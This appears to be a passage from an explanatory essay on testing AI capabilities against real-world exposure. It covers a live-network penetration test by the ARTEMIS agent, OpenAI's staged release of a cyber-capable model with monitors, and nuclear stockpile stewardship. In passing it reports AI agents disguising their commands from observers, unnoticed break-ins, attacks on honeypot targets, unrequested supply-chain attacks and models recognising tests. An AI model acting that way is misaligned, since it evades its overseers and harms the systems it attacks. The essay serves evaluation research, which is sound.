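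When a safety driver brakes, nobody learns whether the car would have stopped by itself. The company can replay the moment in a simulator, but the answer then depends on the simulator's accuracy.

### A live network, with the owner's permission

AI systems can also have some real exposure, because the owner of a computer network can let testers attack it. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Ten security professionals and several AI agents searched for weaknesses. Each professional received $2,000 and agreed to work for at least ten hours.

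The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervising program that divides the work among many copies of a language model. They tried one version built on GPT-5 and another that used several models. To compare the participants, they gave each weakness points for its severity and for the skill needed to find and exploit it.

The version with several models came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. Nine of the 11 weaknesses it reported were real. The GPT-5 version beat five of the professionals, but only six of its 11 reports were correct.

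#### What the sandbox test had missed

Lin and colleagues also tested the GPT-5 version on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises. They compared it with CyAgent, a simpler program for running a language model as an agent.

| Agent | Cybench tasks solved | Real weaknesses found on the live network | Live score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 in ARTEMIS | 48.6% | 6 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5 in CyAgent | 45.9% | 4 | 19.4 |
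| Claude Sonnet 4 in CyAgent | 35% | 4 | 23.6 |

GPT-5 scored almost the same with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent on Cybench's sandboxed tasks, but nearly three times as high with ARTEMIS on the live network. A Cybench task usually involves one machine, so an agent doesn't need to keep track of thousands. On the live network, CyAgent ended its own run in less than two hours, while ARTEMIS continued for 16, of which the researchers counted the first ten.

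The size of this gap is uncertain because each agent ran only once on the network, and the researchers designed both ARTEMIS and the scoring system, which gave extra credit for difficult attacks. If only real weaknesses are counted, the result is six to four.

Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) also argue in *From Controlled to the Wild* that current tests give limited guidance on which agents will do best against real targets. Most of these researchers work for Ethiack, a security company.

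The live network also contained problems that a designer might not have thought to include. One old server used such outdated encryption that modern web browsers could not open it. The professionals gave up on it, but ARTEMIS connected from the command line and broke in. ARTEMIS did worse when it had to click through a graphical interface, and it missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found that way.

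When given hints about four weaknesses it had missed, ARTEMIS found each at least once. It could exploit the flaws but had failed to locate them without help. Poor elicitation can therefore hide an ability in a test on a real network, just as it can in a sandbox.

#### What permission leaves out

A researcher watched each agent throughout and could kill the program, shut down its machine or cut its connection. The university's IT staff also watched the network. No agent went outside the permitted area, but these were models from 2025. In 2026, some of OpenAI's agents disguised their commands, which would make it harder for an observer to know when to stop them.

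The protections also made the test less realistic. IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the test doesn't show whether ARTEMIS could have evaded them. The rules banned phishing and anything that might interrupt the university's work. *Staying on the Attack Path* (2026) notes that testers on working business networks also have to limit aggressive methods such as repeated password guessing. A criminal can use all of these methods, but faces defenders who try to stop the attack.

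### Releasing a model in stages

A test on one network can't show how a model behaves with millions of users. A company can only find that out by releasing the model, but it can start with a few people or with some abilities switched off.

In September 2026, OpenAI gave ordinary customers a version of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards against advanced cyber work. Only a handful of partners got the full cyber abilities at first, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems.

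Automatic monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, and said it would keep adjusting them. Real users are especially useful for these adjustments because they make far more varied requests than testers can invent.

TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered rollout frustrated users, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised wider access soon. Users' frustration is evidence of demand for the model, but not of its safety. To judge the safeguards, outsiders would need to know how often the safeguards block harmless work and how many attacks get past them.

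The first stage of a release is also a poor test of misuse, because the company chooses people it trusts. Suppose one customer in 10,000 would use the model for an attack. A random group of 200 customers would have a 2% chance of including such a person, and a vetted group should have a lower chance. Drug trials can reveal side effects because the volunteers who take the drug are the ones harmed, but the people who would do harm with a hacking tool may not get access until the last stage.

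OpenAI decides whether to send Astra back. It can narrow access to the model again because Astra runs on computers the company controls.

### When nobody can run the real test

Gradual exposure isn't possible with nuclear weapons. At the height of the Cold War, the United States exploded about one warhead a week in Nevada (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016, *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship*). It has exploded none since September 1992, but the heads of its weapons laboratories still assess every year whether the weapons would work.

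Scientists divide the operation of a nuclear weapon into steps, study each step with computer models and experiments, then combine the steps in a large simulation (Department of Energy, 2015). According to the Federation of American Scientists, some of these experiments are "subcritical", which means they use chemical explosives with either too little plutonium for a nuclear explosion or a substitute material.

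Engineers can test other parts at full scale. *The US Is Building a New Truck for Nukes* (Lee, 2026) describes how Sandia National Laboratories used rockets to drive a real weapons truck with fake cargo into a barrier. The engineers will use the results to build a simulation of other kinds of crash.

#### Why the old explosions still matter

The simulations have to reproduce the results of past explosions. Miller (2025), in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, says that designers once had to adjust their models separately for different tests, even of similar weapons. Today, one simulation can often match a whole category of warheads with little adjustment, but no single approach yet matches the entire test record.

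The record also revealed errors in the models. From the 1960s, simulations of past tests seemed to show that the explosions broke the law of conservation of energy. Physicists took about five decades to solve the problem, using better theory, simulations and experiments. Without the real measurements, they might never have known that the models were wrong.

The critic Mark Schneider compares the current approach to putting new aircraft into service without flying them first, and says the laboratories have a vested interest in it. Miller replies that explosions alone never proved a weapon reliable. The United States never tested enough weapons of any type to calculate a failure rate, and it rarely tested one in the way it would be used. Experts had to combine results from the explosions with simulations and component tests, as they do now.

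Miller's report comes from Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that Schneider criticises, so it isn't an independent judgment. But Miller accepts that the method works only if changes to a weapon stay close to what past tests covered and leave enough margin for error.

The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* describes how to measure that margin:

$$\frac{M}{U} = \frac{\text{expected performance} - \text{minimum needed}}{\text{uncertainty}}$$

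Suppose the first stage of a weapon should release 10 units of energy and the second needs at least 7 to work, which leaves a margin of 3 units. If the estimate could be wrong by 1 unit, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 3. The National Academies suggest aiming for a ratio of more than about 3. If a new design raises the uncertainty to 2 units, the ratio falls to 1.5 even though the expected performance hasn't changed.

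They therefore advise keeping any new warhead close to designs that worked, ideally between two of them. They also want designers to check what counts as close enough against past weapons that went wrong. These conditions are hard to meet. In 2007, independent experts reviewed a proposed warhead that nobody would test and concluded that "certification is not yet assured", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel says new nuclear warheads need more work*.

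#### The current position

President Trump ordered nuclear testing to resume in October 2025. The following March, a State Department official told senators that the government hadn't decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026). In May, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said there was still no technical need for explosive tests, though the president might want one for other reasons. TASS, the Russian state news agency, puts the number of past American tests at 1,030 in *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*.

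A new explosion would also give other countries a reason to test. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists expect them to test and catch up on nuclear knowledge. In Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*, Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation, says a global moratorium still exists and warns of a "domino effect" if a major power breaks it.

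#### Where no record exists

The designers of the first nuclear weapons had no earlier nuclear tests to learn from. The United States had never exploded a bomb of the design it dropped on Hiroshima. The National Academies consider it remarkable that the designers predicted the first bombs' power to within a factor of two.

Those designers had equations for much of what would happen inside the bomb, but assessors have no comparable theory of how an AI system's answers would affect a beginner's chance of making a pathogen. They also have no record of attempts to check their predictions against, and nobody should make such attempts to create one. The nearest evidence comes from safe tasks, and even these can give conflicting results, as the written questions and the laboratory trial did.

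Assessors can still estimate how far a system falls short on safe tasks. But without a record, they can't tell how wrong that estimate might be for the dangerous task. In the ratio, they have a rough value for M but none for U, and more tests on safe tasks only make M more precise.

### Correcting a test after an incident

Testers can use a real incident to check their predictions, but only if they wrote the predictions down beforehand. Otherwise, they can easily decide afterwards that the test had pointed to the problem.

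Suppose a company's tests suggest that an AI agent will do something unauthorised in one task in 10,000. The company records this, then monitors a million tasks after release. It expects about 100 incidents and finds 250. Chance would rarely move the total by more than about 20, so the tests must have underestimated the risk, by a factor of about 2.5. If the next model's test result is one in 50,000, the corrected prediction is one in 20,000.

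The comparison is much less useful for very rare events. If the company expects one incident and finds two, the test may still be sound, because chance alone would produce two or more 26% of the time. The count also includes only incidents that somebody has noticed, and Anthropic took seven months to find one of its agents' break-ins.

The correction is accurate only if the next model misleads testers to the same degree. A model that is better at recognising tests may mislead testers more, so the company has to repeat the comparison after every release.

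Sometimes the test needs new content instead of a new number. After the Colgan Air crash, American regulators required airlines to train pilots in full stalls. Earlier training had usually stopped at the stall warning. The regulators also had to raise the standard for simulators, because many couldn't reproduce how an aircraft behaves after it stalls.

OpenAI built a new test based on the attack on Hugging Face. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added a *honeypot*, a tempting target used to see whether they would attack it instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the forbidden targets in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. In AISI's simulations, however, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks it had not been asked to make.

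Astra may have recognised the honeypots, since it often notices that it is being tested. It may also have learned to avoid that kind of target without becoming more careful about others. OpenAI could check the second explanation by changing the type of target and the reason for attacking it, while keeping the original test to see whether the old problem returns.
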